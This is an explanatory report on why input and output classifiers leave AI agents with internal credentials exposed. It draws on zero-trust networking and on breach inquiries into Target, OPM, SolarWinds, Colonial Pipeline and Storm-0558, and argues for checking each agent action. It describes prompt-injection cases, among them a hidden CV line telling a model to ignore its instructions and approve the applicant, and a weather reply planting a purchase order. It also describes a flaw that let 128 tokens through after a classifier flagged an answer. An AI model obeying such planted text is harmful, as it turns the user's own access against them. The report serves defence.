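# Input and output filters for AI agents with internal access, and the case for checking every action

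## How filtered models, agents and walled networks work

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Companies that offer these models to the public often add filters, which are separate programs that read what users type and what the model writes, and block whatever they score as harmful. Companies also run the same models as agents. An agent is a language model that chooses and executes tool calls in a loop until it finishes a task. A tool call is a single action, such as running a shell command, querying a database or sending an email. An agent inside a company needs logins for most of these actions.

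Some security specialists think that relying on filters for AI agents with internal access repeats an old mistake of corporate networks, which guarded the boundary with the internet and trusted whatever was inside. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Brauchler imagined a web whose engineers put a filter in front of simple static pages in 1991 and kept it as the first and often only defence as the web grew more complex. Brauchler thinks the industry has approached AI the same way. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly likewise calls input filtering a defence of "the wrong perimeter", though it also calls it necessary. The proposed remedy is per-action verification, which means checking each tool call before it runs.

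### One request through a chat model

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how to remove rust from a bicycle chain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filters such a request. The first filter, the input classifier, reads the whole prompt. It is a language model that the researchers trained further only to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They generated its training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.

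The bicycle question passes, and the model starts to answer. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, p(y = 1 | t₁…tₖ), where t₁…tₖ are the first k tokens and y = 1 means that the complete answer is harmful. The system cuts the answer off as soon as this estimate exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold reduces the false-negative rate (the share of dangerous items that get through) but raises the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that the filter blocks).

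A classifier's flag stops an answer only if other software acts on it in time. While outside testers were attacking an early version, a programming error delayed that step, and they could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Newer filters see more of the conversation. An answer can look innocent alone but harmful next to the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate filters with one that reads the answer together with its prompt. A probe that reuses the model's own internal activations, and so needs very little compute, first screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. Because the probe's flags don't trigger refusals directly, it can tolerate many false alarms. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guard model that anyone can download, reads a short policy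 with 27 categories, then the prompt, then the response, and also produces a verdict at every token. Its policy counts a response as unsafe if it gives "operational uplift", meaning practical help towards harm. All of these filters assess whether text is dangerous to give to a reader.

### An agent through four tool calls

In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model. The software processes each output, for instance by calling a function the model has selected, and puts the result into the next prompt. So when an agent queries a database, the model only writes the request. An ordinary program around the model, often called the harness, carries it out.

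Suppose an analyst at a retailer tells an agent to find out why last night's sales export failed, fix it and inform the finance team. The analyst's login session, a database password and a token for the mail server are all in the harness or in files on the machine that runs it.

1. The agent requests a search of the support tickets. The harness runs the search under the analyst's login and pastes the results into the model's next prompt. An outside supplier wrote one of those tickets.
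2. The agent requests a query on the export job's records. The harness connects with the database password, which at this company also permits deleting tables.
3. The agent requests a shell command that reruns the export script. The command is one short line, and its effect depends on what the script contains.
4. The agent requests an email to the finance list with the export attached, and the harness sends it with the mail token.

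The agent then tells the analyst in two sentences that the job is done. In the simplest arrangement, the input classifier has checked the analyst's instruction and the output classifier has checked those two sentences. Both texts are harmless, but neither classifier has checked the four actions the agent took in between.

An operator can also run the classifiers over tool results and the text of each tool call. This helps because a filter would then check the supplier's ticket for planted instructions. But the output classifier would still score the words of the shell command for dangerous content. It has no access to the script, the membership of the finance list or the rule about who may see sales figures, and those facts determine whether steps 3 and 4 do damage. A filter that received those facts and decided whether the call should run would be an action reviewer, the name for any person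 or model with that job.

The reach of an agent's credentials depends on the site. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined agents on the shared supercomputers that scientists use, where an agent inherits all of its user's login tickets, keys and job permissions. A researcher with access to three projects gives the agent access to all three datasets at once, whatever the task.

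### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People confuse two common kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards forbid, usually an answer. A prompt injection consists of instructions that a third party plants in content an agent reads, to redirect the agent from its user's task. NIST points out that the user is often the one harmed. The software developer Willison (2024) complained of seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. NIST's terminology adds to the confusion, because it includes "direct" prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. For agents, injections planted by third parties matter most.

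*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one stream of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by specifying in advance which part of a query is command and which is data. Language models have no such division, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

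The older name for this situation is the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and draws the practical rule that the worst outcome of an injection is whatever would happen if the attacker controlled the agent's tools directly.

A jailbreak usually aims at a forbidden subject, which a classifier can learn to recognise, but an injection may not involve one. In one of Brauchler's examples, a user asks an agent with a purchasing tool about the weather, and the weather service replies that it is sunny and adds an instruction to buy a hundred copies of a book. A list of dangerous topics would not include buying books. Developers also train filters specifically to detect injections, but those filters have to recognise a sentence that is out of place, which is harder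 to define than a dangerous topic such as nerve gas.

### Walls and checkpoints

Perimeter security, or castle-and-moat, means defending a network at its outer boundary and trusting what is inside. Staff log in once, and their machines can then reach many servers. The weakness is that an attacker who takes over one machine can move from it to others on the same network, which specialists call lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020, NIST Special Publication 800-207) describes such movement past the perimeter as "unhindered" and sets out the alternative.

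Zero trust, a term from the analyst John Kindervag, is a security design that checks every request against policy, wherever the request comes from. Rose and colleagues give the example of an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area beyond it counts as safe. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. A checkpoint cannot apply rules to anything that happens beyond it, so designers gain control by moving checkpoints closer to the things that need protection and making the zones behind them small.

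Each checkpoint has a decision point, which decides whether a request may go ahead, and an enforcement point, which carries out the decision. For example, when an employee's laptop requests access to the personnel database, the enforcement point holds the request while the decision point checks who is making it, from what device, whether the device has its security updates and whether the request fits the person's habits. If the decision point approves the request, the enforcement point opens a connection, monitors it and eventually closes it. The 128 stray tokens in Anthropic's test resulted from a failure of enforcement after a sound decision.

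The publication lists seven tenets. An organisation should treat every data source and service as a resource to protect, and secure all communication, even inside its own building. It should grant access for one session at a time and follow least privilege, giving each user, program or agent only the access its task needs. Its access policy should take account of circumstances such as the state of the device. It should monitor all its machines, strictly enforce authentication and authorisation before allowing any access, and use what it learns from its logs to improve the rules.

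Rose and colleagues call for access to be granted session by session, but they allow that the check on a requester may have happened only "sometime recently". A policy can require a new check when someone requests a different resource or behaves oddly, but an agent with an open database session could run many queries without one. Verifying every action an agent takes is therefore stricter than what SP 800-207 requires of networks.

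Rose and colleagues also describe the limits of zero trust. An attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious employee, can still reach whatever the account may reach, so a stolen personnel login still opens the personnel database. Attackers may also target the decision point, and if it goes down, work can stop across the whole organisation. The authors expect most organisations to keep a mixture of perimeter and zero trust security. Two years before the term prompt injection was coined, they warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker has no right to do. They had in mind the automated tools that administer network security, but the concern also applies to AI agents.

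### How far the comparison goes

| Walled network | Filtered agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wall: a firewall at the boundary | Filter: input and output classifiers | A basic firewall sorts traffic by address and connection type, a classifier sorts text by meaning |
| Internal network | Tools and credentials within the agent's reach | Many tools also reach out to the internet |
| Stolen login | Hijacked agent | The thief holds the login, while the injector only steers the program that holds it |
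| Lateral movement | Chained tool calls | The intruder spreads from system to system, while the agent may do its damage entirely within its permissions |

The most basic mismatch is that an intruder is an outsider who means harm, while an agent is an insider that the company invited and equipped. An agent can do damage without any attacker, for example by deleting the wrong table because it misread a request. It is more like a careless new employee with an administrator's password than a burglar. Zero trust addresses carelessness through least privilege, but most of its mechanisms verify who is making a request, and an agent's identity is seldom in doubt. Li and colleagues make the same point about hijacked agents, which pass every identity and permission check because their credentials are real. Anthropic, which builds filters, concedes in *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) that traditional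 access controls will not keep agents from misusing permissions they legitimately have.

### Four claims

The critics' argument is really four claims, and they could come apart.

Claim A is that some hostile content gets past any filter. Evidence on it comes from mathematical results about what a classifier can decide and from experiments in which people attack filters for hours and count their successes. Hardly anybody disputes the claim as stated. Cunningham and colleagues themselves write that no defence is perfectly robust, and NIST warns that a filter and the model behind it may fail on the same inputs. The open questions are how much gets through and how hard an attacker has to work, since a filter is worth having if each breach takes an expert a hundred hours.

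Claim B is that few internal checks cover what the agent does after that. Because this is a claim about practice, the evidence has to come from incident reports and surveys of how organisations set up their systems. Investigations of ordinary network breaches can show what happened when companies trusted activity inside their networks, but they apply to agents only by analogy. Incident reports also underrepresent internal checks that work, because an attack stopped by one rarely produces a report.

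Claim C is that harm can start inside, with no hostile input to filter. A single well-documented case would prove that this can happen. Measuring how often it happens, compared with attacks from outside, would require incident reports detailed enough to rule out an attacker, or controlled tests in which researchers give agents harmless tasks and record what the agents break. If nearly all damage traced back to planted text, better input filters would look like a much stronger answer than the critics allow.

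Claim D, the last, is that checking each action catches what filters miss and that the burden of checking is bearable. It needs the most evidence because it has two parts. The best evidence for the first part is a controlled test that runs the same agent against the same attacks with and without the check. The relevant evidence for the second is the share of harmless actions the check blocks, the delay it adds and, where people approve actions, records of whether they still read what they approve. Statistics on networks with internal checks are only indirect evidence.

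A check's effectiveness also depends on what it examines. O'Reilly's article recommends fixed rules in ordinary code, because the same tricks that work on the first language model could work on a second one acting as reviewer. In its example, a purchasing agent can pay only registered vendors, cannot pay any invoice above $50,000 and needs a person's approval above $10,000. These rules would block an injected request to pay $1.2 million, but a false $9,000 invoice in a registered vendor's name would satisfy all three. Some designs try to close that kind of gap with information-flow labels, which record where data came from or who may see it and stay attached to the data as the agent uses it. A rule could then refuse the $9,000 payment because the request came from a stranger's email, though it might also refuse a genuine invoice that arrived the same way.

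## Breach investigations of networks that trusted their inside

Companies ran networks with guarded boundaries for decades before AI agents had access to them. Official inquiries into some of the worst break-ins describe what intruders did once they were inside. These inquiries are the oldest evidence on claim B, that few internal checks cover what happens behind the boundary.

### The chewy centre

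Engineers knew about the weakness as early as 1990, when William Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories published *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway*, a paper about the machine between the company's internal network and the internet. Cheswick called the arrangement "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". It was still reasonable, because looking after one gateway takes much less work than securing every machine behind it.

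Trusting the inside of a network became riskier as companies gave suppliers, contractors and travelling staff their own access. In 2004 a group of corporate security chiefs founded the Jericho Forum, which campaigned for "de-perimeterisation", meaning networks that depend less on a guarded boundary. In 2010 Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, set out zero trust in the report *No More Chewy Centers*. According to *Never Trust, Always Verify*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, he argued that perimeter defences leave an organisation exposed to insiders as well as outsiders.

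### Operation Aurora and BeyondCorp

Earlier that year Google had disclosed a break-in that was part of Operation Aurora, a series of attacks from China that also hit Yahoo, Adobe, Dow Chemical, Morgan Stanley and more than two dozen other companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an inquiry into a later attack, gives the fullest official description of the intruders. They stole intellectual property from Google and got into targeted Gmail accounts. They also wanted to learn how companies controlled logins, including where the source code was kept, which engineers had written it, and how the companies managed the cryptographic keys behind login cookies.

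When Google announced the Aurora attack in January 2010, it did not explain how the intruders had entered or how long they had been inside, so the attack is a poor case for judging which internal check was missing. It matters more for what Google built afterwards. BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page about the redesign, dates the start of the work to the attack.

Google's engineers described the new system in a series of papers titled *BeyondCorp*. Ward (2014) explained that once an attacker breaches the perimeter, the company's privileged internal network is relatively easy to reach. Google therefore decided to do without a privileged internal network and move its corporate applications onto the internet. An employee in the office would get no more trust than one in a café. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues explained that the system assigns a level, or "tier",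 of access based on the device, its state and the person using it. Requests go through a front end that Spear, Cittadini and Saltonstall (2016) called the Access Proxy. Among other things, they had to work out how to enforce company policy across all of Google's internal services.

This design limits lateral movement, because taking over one machine in the building no longer gives an attacker access to the others by default. It does less to prevent misuse of legitimate access, since an AI agent running on an employee's well-maintained laptop would pass all of these checks. Google's papers are the company's account of its own system, and they can't establish whether BeyondCorp would have stopped Aurora.

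### Target, 2013

In November 2013, thieves entered the network of Target, an American retail chain, with a login they had stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) was written before Target had finished its own investigation and relies on press coverage and security companies' analyses, so parts of its reconstruction are guesswork. Fazio had remote access to Target's network for billing, contracts and project management. At least two months before the breach, the thieves sent Fazio emails carrying malware. Fazio reportedly relied on the free version of an anti-malware program, which gave no real-time protection.

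The thieves got into Target's network on November 12 with a billing login, which should not have given them a way to reach the payment terminals. By November 30 they had infected most of the terminals with software that copied unencrypted card details from the terminals' memory. The Senate staff could not establish how the thieves had reached them. A former member of Target's security team thought the supplier portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. Others suspected a default account in a commercial management program. Mainly because the thieves had reached Target's most sensitive systems, the staff concluded that the company had apparently failed to isolate them.

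FireEye detection software inside Target's network raised urgent alerts each time the thieves installed the program that would carry the data out. The first came on November 30, two days before any data left. Antivirus software from another company had flagged the same server around November 28. FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to, and the security team did not react. As a possible excuse, the Senate staff noted that the alert had a generic name and that people who see many such alerts may mistake one more for a false alarm.

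The thieves sent the data out over about two weeks, between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to blend in with the shops' busy hours. Target learned of the breach on December 12, when the Department of Justice contacted it. The thieves had taken about 40 million card accounts, plus names, addresses and other personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target was certified as compliant with the card industry's security standard in September, two months before the thieves arrived.

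The Target breach complicates claim D, that checking inside catches what the boundary misses. An internal check detected the thieves, but no action followed because the check could only notify people. In Rose and colleagues' terms, Target had something like a decision point without an enforcement point.

### The Office of Personnel Management, 2014–15

Intruders stole security clearance investigation files from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). These files cover matters such as applicants' debts, drug use and mental health. The House Oversight Committee spent a year investigating the breach, and the security news site Krebs on Security (2016) summarised the committee's 241-page report.

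On March 20, 2014, a government response team told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM decided to watch the intruder for a while to learn from its activity. On May 7, during this monitoring, a second intruder logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a background investigation contractor, and installed a back door. On May 27, OPM expelled the first intruder in an operation it called the "Big Bang" and believed it had dealt with the problem.

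The second intruder stayed and took the background files in July and August, 4.2 million personnel records in December, and fingerprints the following March. OPM found the first sign of this intruder on April 15, 2015, more than eleven months after the KeyPoint login. By then the intruder had taken background information on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million.

The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) found that requiring a second factor for remote logins, such as a code from a phone as well as a password, would have kept the intruder from continuing to use the network. It also recommended that federal agencies reorganise their security around zero trust. Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, argued in an article that the intruders could move freely once inside and that zero trust would have "profoundly limited" them.

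That seems plausible, but it depends on details the committee did not have. The committee admitted that it could not fully establish how and when the attackers had entered, largely because OPM had so little view of its own traffic. Even a strict least-privilege policy might have let the KeyPoint login open some background files, because KeyPoint's staff did background investigations. No investigator needs 21.5 million of them, though, and a limit on how many files one account could fetch might have greatly reduced the loss. This kind of check, which is different from verifying who the user is, was rare. Three years later, Nextgov's *White House* (2018) covered a White House review in which only 27 percent of federal agencies could detect and investigate attempts to access large amounts of their data.

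The committee's Democrats did not endorse the report. Federal News Network reported that their senior member, Elijah Cummings, thought the biggest deficiency was in the security requirements for contractors. According to Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*, the Democrats also pointed out that the attackers had stolen some of the records directly from contractors. Zero trust inside OPM's network would not have protected those records.

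### SolarWinds, 2020

The intruders at Target and OPM logged in as contractors, but the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service found a way into thousands of networks without first logging in to any of them. It broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors networks and manages the devices on them, and tested whether it could insert code into Orion. From February 2020, it hid a back door in a file that went out with Orion's updates. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), by the US Congress's auditors, GAO.

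A firewall offers little protection against an update that the customer has chosen to install. The SolarWinds update came from an approved supplier through the usual channel, and installing updates promptly is standard security advice. Of all these breaches, SolarWinds is the closest to a prompt injection, because the hostile instructions arrived inside material that the system had good reason to fetch, and a program with wide authority then ran them. The comparison is imperfect, since an update is supposed to contain instructions and a support ticket is not.

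The intruders used the back door against a small, valuable part of the 18,000. The Washington Times (2021) counted nine federal agencies and 100 companies as victims. The purpose was espionage, so the loss is hard to quantify. FireEye, whose alerts Target had ignored, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about nine months after the back door first went into the updates. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the government's own costly defences had missed the attack.

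It is harder to say which internal check was missing in this case than in Target's. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) was meant to summarise the incident, describe the federal response and collect lessons, not to determine which control would have stopped the attack. It also reports that the evidence was limited because some agencies had preserved much less data than others. GAO first dated the break-in at SolarWinds to September 2019, but later revised this to as early as January 2019, based on the account of the company's chief executive.

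Still, some checks look more promising than others. An identity check would have let Orion through, since Orion was a genuine program doing its usual job. Least privilege is hard to apply to software that manages a whole network, or to an agent with a broad enough task, because the job requires wide access. A rule about outgoing connections might have worked better, because an intruder has to communicate with a back door to use it. GovCIO Media's *Government Moves to Implement Comprehensive Zero Trust Security* quotes Mill, a federal official who thought agencies would never predict every such attack. Mill wanted them to stop an attacker who takes over one machine from using it to "rummage around" the rest.

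### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On May 7, 2021, the company learned that a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted its business computers and was demanding a ransom. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified a month later that he believed the attackers had used an old VPN profile that the company had not meant to keep in service (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, hearing transcript, 2022). A VPN connects a remote computer to the internal network. This one required only a password, with no second factor (Insurance Journal, *Hackers Only Needed a Single Password to Disrupt Colonial Pipeline, CEO Testifies*, 2021).

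Once inside, DarkSide copied nearly 100 gigabytes in two hours and then locked the systems. An alarm read the next morning would have come too late to stop the theft. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, about $4.4 million, and the Department of Justice later recovered 63.7 of them.

Most of the public harm came from Colonial's own precaution. The company disconnected the systems that run the pipeline to keep the attackers from reaching them, and this stopped the fuel. Drivers panic-bought petrol and many stations ran out. If Colonial had been confident that nobody could get from the business network to the pipeline controls, it might have kept pumping, although a cautious operator might have shut down anyway. Internal barriers are valuable partly because they help defenders judge how much they can safely leave running.

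The missing safeguard that drew the most attention at the Colonial hearing was a second factor at remote login. The House committee named the same safeguard for OPM, and the Senate staff suggested it for Target's suppliers. A second factor at remote login strengthens the network's boundary. Advocates of zero trust tend to pass over the fact that, in three of these breaches, investigators thought a stronger boundary could have stopped or seriously hindered the attack. By the same reasoning, a company whose agents read hostile email should want better input filters as well as checks on what the agents do.

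The US government drew the broader conclusion in January 2022, when the White House's *Office of Management and Budget Releases Federal Strategy* (2022) announced that the government "can no longer depend on conventional perimeter-based defenses". eSecurity Planet's *White House Boosts Zero Trust with New Cybersecurity Strategy* notes that the decision came after the SolarWinds and Colonial attacks, and quotes an official describing the aim as "continual verification of each user, device, application, and transaction". Taken literally, verifying each transaction goes further than what Rose and colleagues asked for, and is close to the per-action verification that critics want for agents.

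### The stolen signing key, 2023

Much of the new federal strategy depends on identity, which Mill called its first pillar. Mill also mentioned that some people describe zero trust as moving the boundary from the network to identity. In May 2023 a group of hackers got past that boundary too.

When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a short digital statement of who the person is, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and, if it is valid, opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can create a validly signed token in anyone's name. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators connect to the Chinese government, had obtained one of these keys.

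The Cyber Safety Review Board found that two failures made the key so powerful. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. But the company was still replacing keys of this type by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It also had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams that an old key was still active.

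The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and enterprise keys through one common service. It did not adequately update the software that had to tell the two kinds apart, so the mail service accepted consumer signatures for government and company mailboxes. The key could open practically any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

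Storm-0558 used this access sparingly. It read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Checking the tokens more often would not have helped, because a forged token with a valid signature passes every time.

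A different internal check did detect the intrusion. The State Department's security team had paid for a premium licence that included a log of every program that opened a mailbox. Over three years of dealing with suspicious mailbox access, the team had written its own alert rules, one of which it called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rules compared the programs opening mailboxes with the normal pattern. In mid-June, about a month after the first known access, they raised several alerts. The activity could have been innocent, and Big Yellow Taxi had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

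The rule worked because it did not depend on the token. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA imitated the attack, it concluded that the intruders could not have taken the mail without leaving entries in that log. But this protection was expensive, and few, if any, of the other victims had bought the licence. The Board also heard that few organisations examined the log in detail, and it thought smaller ones would find this difficult.

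The case counts against relying on identity and somewhat in favour of watching behaviour. It doesn't show that token checks are hopeless, because the Board judged that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud providers maintained security controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but still did not know when the Board finished its review. Google connected at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora, which had shown its interest in login keys 14 years earlier. Rose and colleagues had warned that attackers would target the decision point, and a signing key is a large part of one. A company that sends every agent action to one central reviewer would give attackers a similar target.

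| Breach | Way in | Time until discovery | Who or what revealed it | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Contractor's stolen login | 30 days | Department of Justice | 40 million card accounts, up to 70 million customer records |
| OPM, second intruder | Contractor's login | Over 11 months | OPM | Background files on 21.5 million people |
| SolarWinds | Trusted software update | About 9 months from the first altered update | FireEye, itself a victim | Access to nine federal agencies and 100 companies |
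| Colonial Pipeline | Password for an old VPN profile | Discovered when the attack took effect | The ransomware | Pipeline shutdown, $4.4 million ransom |
| Exchange Online | Forged tokens | About a month | State Department, a customer | Mail from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts |

### Walls that held and checks that might have worked

Investigators examined all of these networks because their boundaries had failed. The inquiries record the successful attacks, but nobody has counted the attempts, so the inquiries would read the same whether serious attackers had tried 60 comparable networks or six million. They therefore cannot show how often a boundary fails, which is the open question in claim A, that some hostile content gets past any filter.

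Official inquiries follow large losses. If a supplier's stolen login had opened only the billing system, it would not have prompted a Senate report, so the record probably makes internal checks look rarer than they were.

Nobody can know whether an internal check would have stopped a past breach. To claim that it would have is to assume that the check would have covered the intruder's route, that somebody would have acted on the result, which nobody did at Target, and that the intruder would then have given up. Storm-0558 did not give up. When Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, the group almost immediately started phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Microsoft took this as a sign that its fix had worked, and it may well have been right, but the group had switched methods within days. Internal checks may often delay a loss instead of preventing it. At Colonial, where the theft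 took two hours, even a short delay could have helped a great deal.

With those limits, the cases support claim B best. At Target and OPM, weak internal controls let a breach that began with one contractor's login become a national scandal. An agent with an administrator's password and no check on its actions is in a comparable position. The cases don't show how many companies run agents that way.

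These breaches give claim A limited support, because only SolarWinds involved hostile content that the boundary could have examined and misjudged. The attackers in the other break-ins used working passwords rather than disguised content, so those cases provide little evidence about text classifiers. None of the breaches supports claim C, that harm can start inside with no hostile input, because each began with an outsider who meant to get in.

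The record is mixed on claim D, and none of the networks in the record checked every action before allowing it. The one internal check that clearly helped was the State Department's rule, but it raised alerts after the intruders had been reading mail for about a month, and blocking them required Microsoft's help.

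## Breach statistics and surveys on checking inside the network

Official inquiries cover a few famous breaches. For ordinary ones, two of the main yearly sources are Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Verizon, an American telecoms company, and Mandiant, Google's incident response business, both sell security services. Neither company set out to test whether organisations that check activity inside their networks fare better, but some of their figures are relevant.

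### How a case gets into the statistics

Verizon collects anonymised records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers, and adds publicly disclosed cases. Its analysts code each record in a common format that lists who acted, what they did and what they affected. A case counts as a breach only if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data.

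Verizon's sample leaves out blocked attacks, as the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue notes in an appendix to the report. The official inquiries have the same gap. Verizon also gathered more cases in bulk this year from public extortion campaigns, and it acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented. The margin of error for breaches, 0.9 percentage points, accounts for random sampling but not for these biases.

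Mandiant bases its breach statistics on its own investigations, which totalled more than 500,000 hours in 2025. One firm's investigators can reconstruct intrusions more consistently than a hundred contributors can, but their cases probably over-represent organisations that can afford a specialist and attacks serious enough to need one.

| | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2024 to October 2025 | January to December 2025 |
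| Cases | More than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries | Its own investigations |
| Began with a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Began with stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Began with phishing messages | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Began with live deception, such as a phone call | 6% | 11% |

### Stolen logins

Attackers used stolen logins to get into Target and OPM, but breaches now start less often with a stolen login than with a software flaw. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell from 22 percent to 13 percent in a year. Part of that drop occurred because Verizon began counting live deception as a separate way in. Under the old method, the share would have been 16 percent. Mandiant's share for stolen credentials fell from 16 percent to 9 percent.

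Attackers abuse logins more often after they get inside a network than to get in. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39 percent of breaches, three times the share that began with it.

The figures also support stronger boundaries. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited by attackers, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median full fix took 43 days. A company that wanted fewer breaches could reasonably spend money on faster patching before spending any on internal checks.

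Verizon's data are also relevant to claim C, that harm can start inside with no hostile input. Employees' mistakes, such as sending files to the wrong person, account for 8 percent of breaches, and misuse of legitimate access accounts for 3 percent. Two editions earlier, the shares were 25 percent and 8 percent. They probably fell partly because extortion cases are now collected in bulk, which adds outside attacks to the total but hardly any mistakes. The statistics therefore confirm that harm can start inside an ordinary network, but they give a poor estimate of how often it does.

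### Time to detection

Mandiant reports dwell time, the number of days an attacker is present before anyone detects the intrusion. The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024 but down from 416 in 2011. Victims discovered 52 percent of the intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43 percent the year before.

In 2025, the median dwell time was 9 days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when they learned of it from outside. The difference is more likely to come from the mix of cases than from internal monitoring, because the two medians were 10 and 11 days in 2024, and monitoring is unlikely to have become that much more valuable in a year. The 2025 cases included many espionage groups and North Korean IT workers who had taken jobs under false identities. Both had a median dwell time of 122 days and try to look like ordinary users.

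A short dwell time can also mean that the attackers succeeded quickly. When attackers revealed themselves, typically with a ransom note, the median dwell time was seven days, and they had usually achieved their goal by then.

Another Mandiant finding favours checks that block actions over checks that only raise an alarm. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass their access to a partner. Mandiant's online *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the median time from break-in to hand-off as 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The partner may still wait before acting, so defenders sometimes have longer, as Target's did.

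### Lateral movement

Intruders who move through a network often use the same tools as its administrators. Mandiant recorded misuse of remote services, which let someone log in to one machine from another, at a rate of 30.6 percent. Microsoft's Remote Desktop alone accounted for 22.1 percent. These figures probably undercount lateral movement, since attackers have other methods and some delete the evidence.

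Verizon used attack graphs to examine how far an intruder could get. These graphs map the permissions that connect users, groups and machines. One permission may let its holder change an object that grants further permissions, so a chain of small permissions can lead from an ordinary account to control of the network. A common weakness arises when an administrator logs in to an ordinary employee's computer, where an intruder can copy the administrator's credentials from memory. In 16 percent of the organisations, someone with a low-level account had at least an 80 percent chance of taking over a key administrative account or system.

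That is good evidence for claim B, that few internal checks cover what happens behind the boundary, at least for a substantial minority of networks. It is weaker evidence that least privilege would fix the problem. Verizon also went through 157 catalogued techniques for stealing credentials or gaining higher privileges. The catalogue recommends restricting permissions against about 65 percent of them and patching against only about 10 percent. But these percentages only count recommendations, and a defence recommended against a hundred rare techniques may stop fewer attacks than one that works against a single common technique.

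### The federal mandate and its audits

The US government's attempt to adopt zero trust is unusually well documented because its auditors publish their findings. The effort began with Executive Order 14028, signed in May 2021. In January 2022, the White House budget office (OMB) issued the federal strategy as memorandum M-22-09, which gave agencies 19 tasks to complete by September 30, 2024.

Six months after that deadline, NASA's inspector general published *Audit of NASA's Zero Trust Architecture* (2025). It found that NASA had made progress on its corporate systems but had not started on its mission systems or those of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. NASA also had no inventory of its old systems, some of which may never be suitable for zero trust. The auditors thought modern security methods were probably too risky for Voyager 1, a spacecraft that has been flying for almost 50 years and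 is more than 15 billion miles away.

The IRS was further behind on protecting its data. It rated itself at the lowest of four stages on five of eight data functions, including control over who can access data, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing Zero Trust Data Principles* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. By October 2025 it had added 41 of its 187 data stores to its central inventory. It had also cancelled further encryption after June 2025, which left 126 systems unencrypted, though officials later said they planned to resume. The servers that hold the encryption keys are in restricted areas, and at two sites staff let the auditors into such areas without signing the log.

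TIGTA found that the IRS had bought and deployed two products that can label data automatically, but had not turned that function on because it had trouble setting the policies. Efforts to put information-flow labels on the data that agents use could run into the same problem. Software can enforce a label only after somebody has decided what counts as sensitive, and a large organisation may take years to decide.

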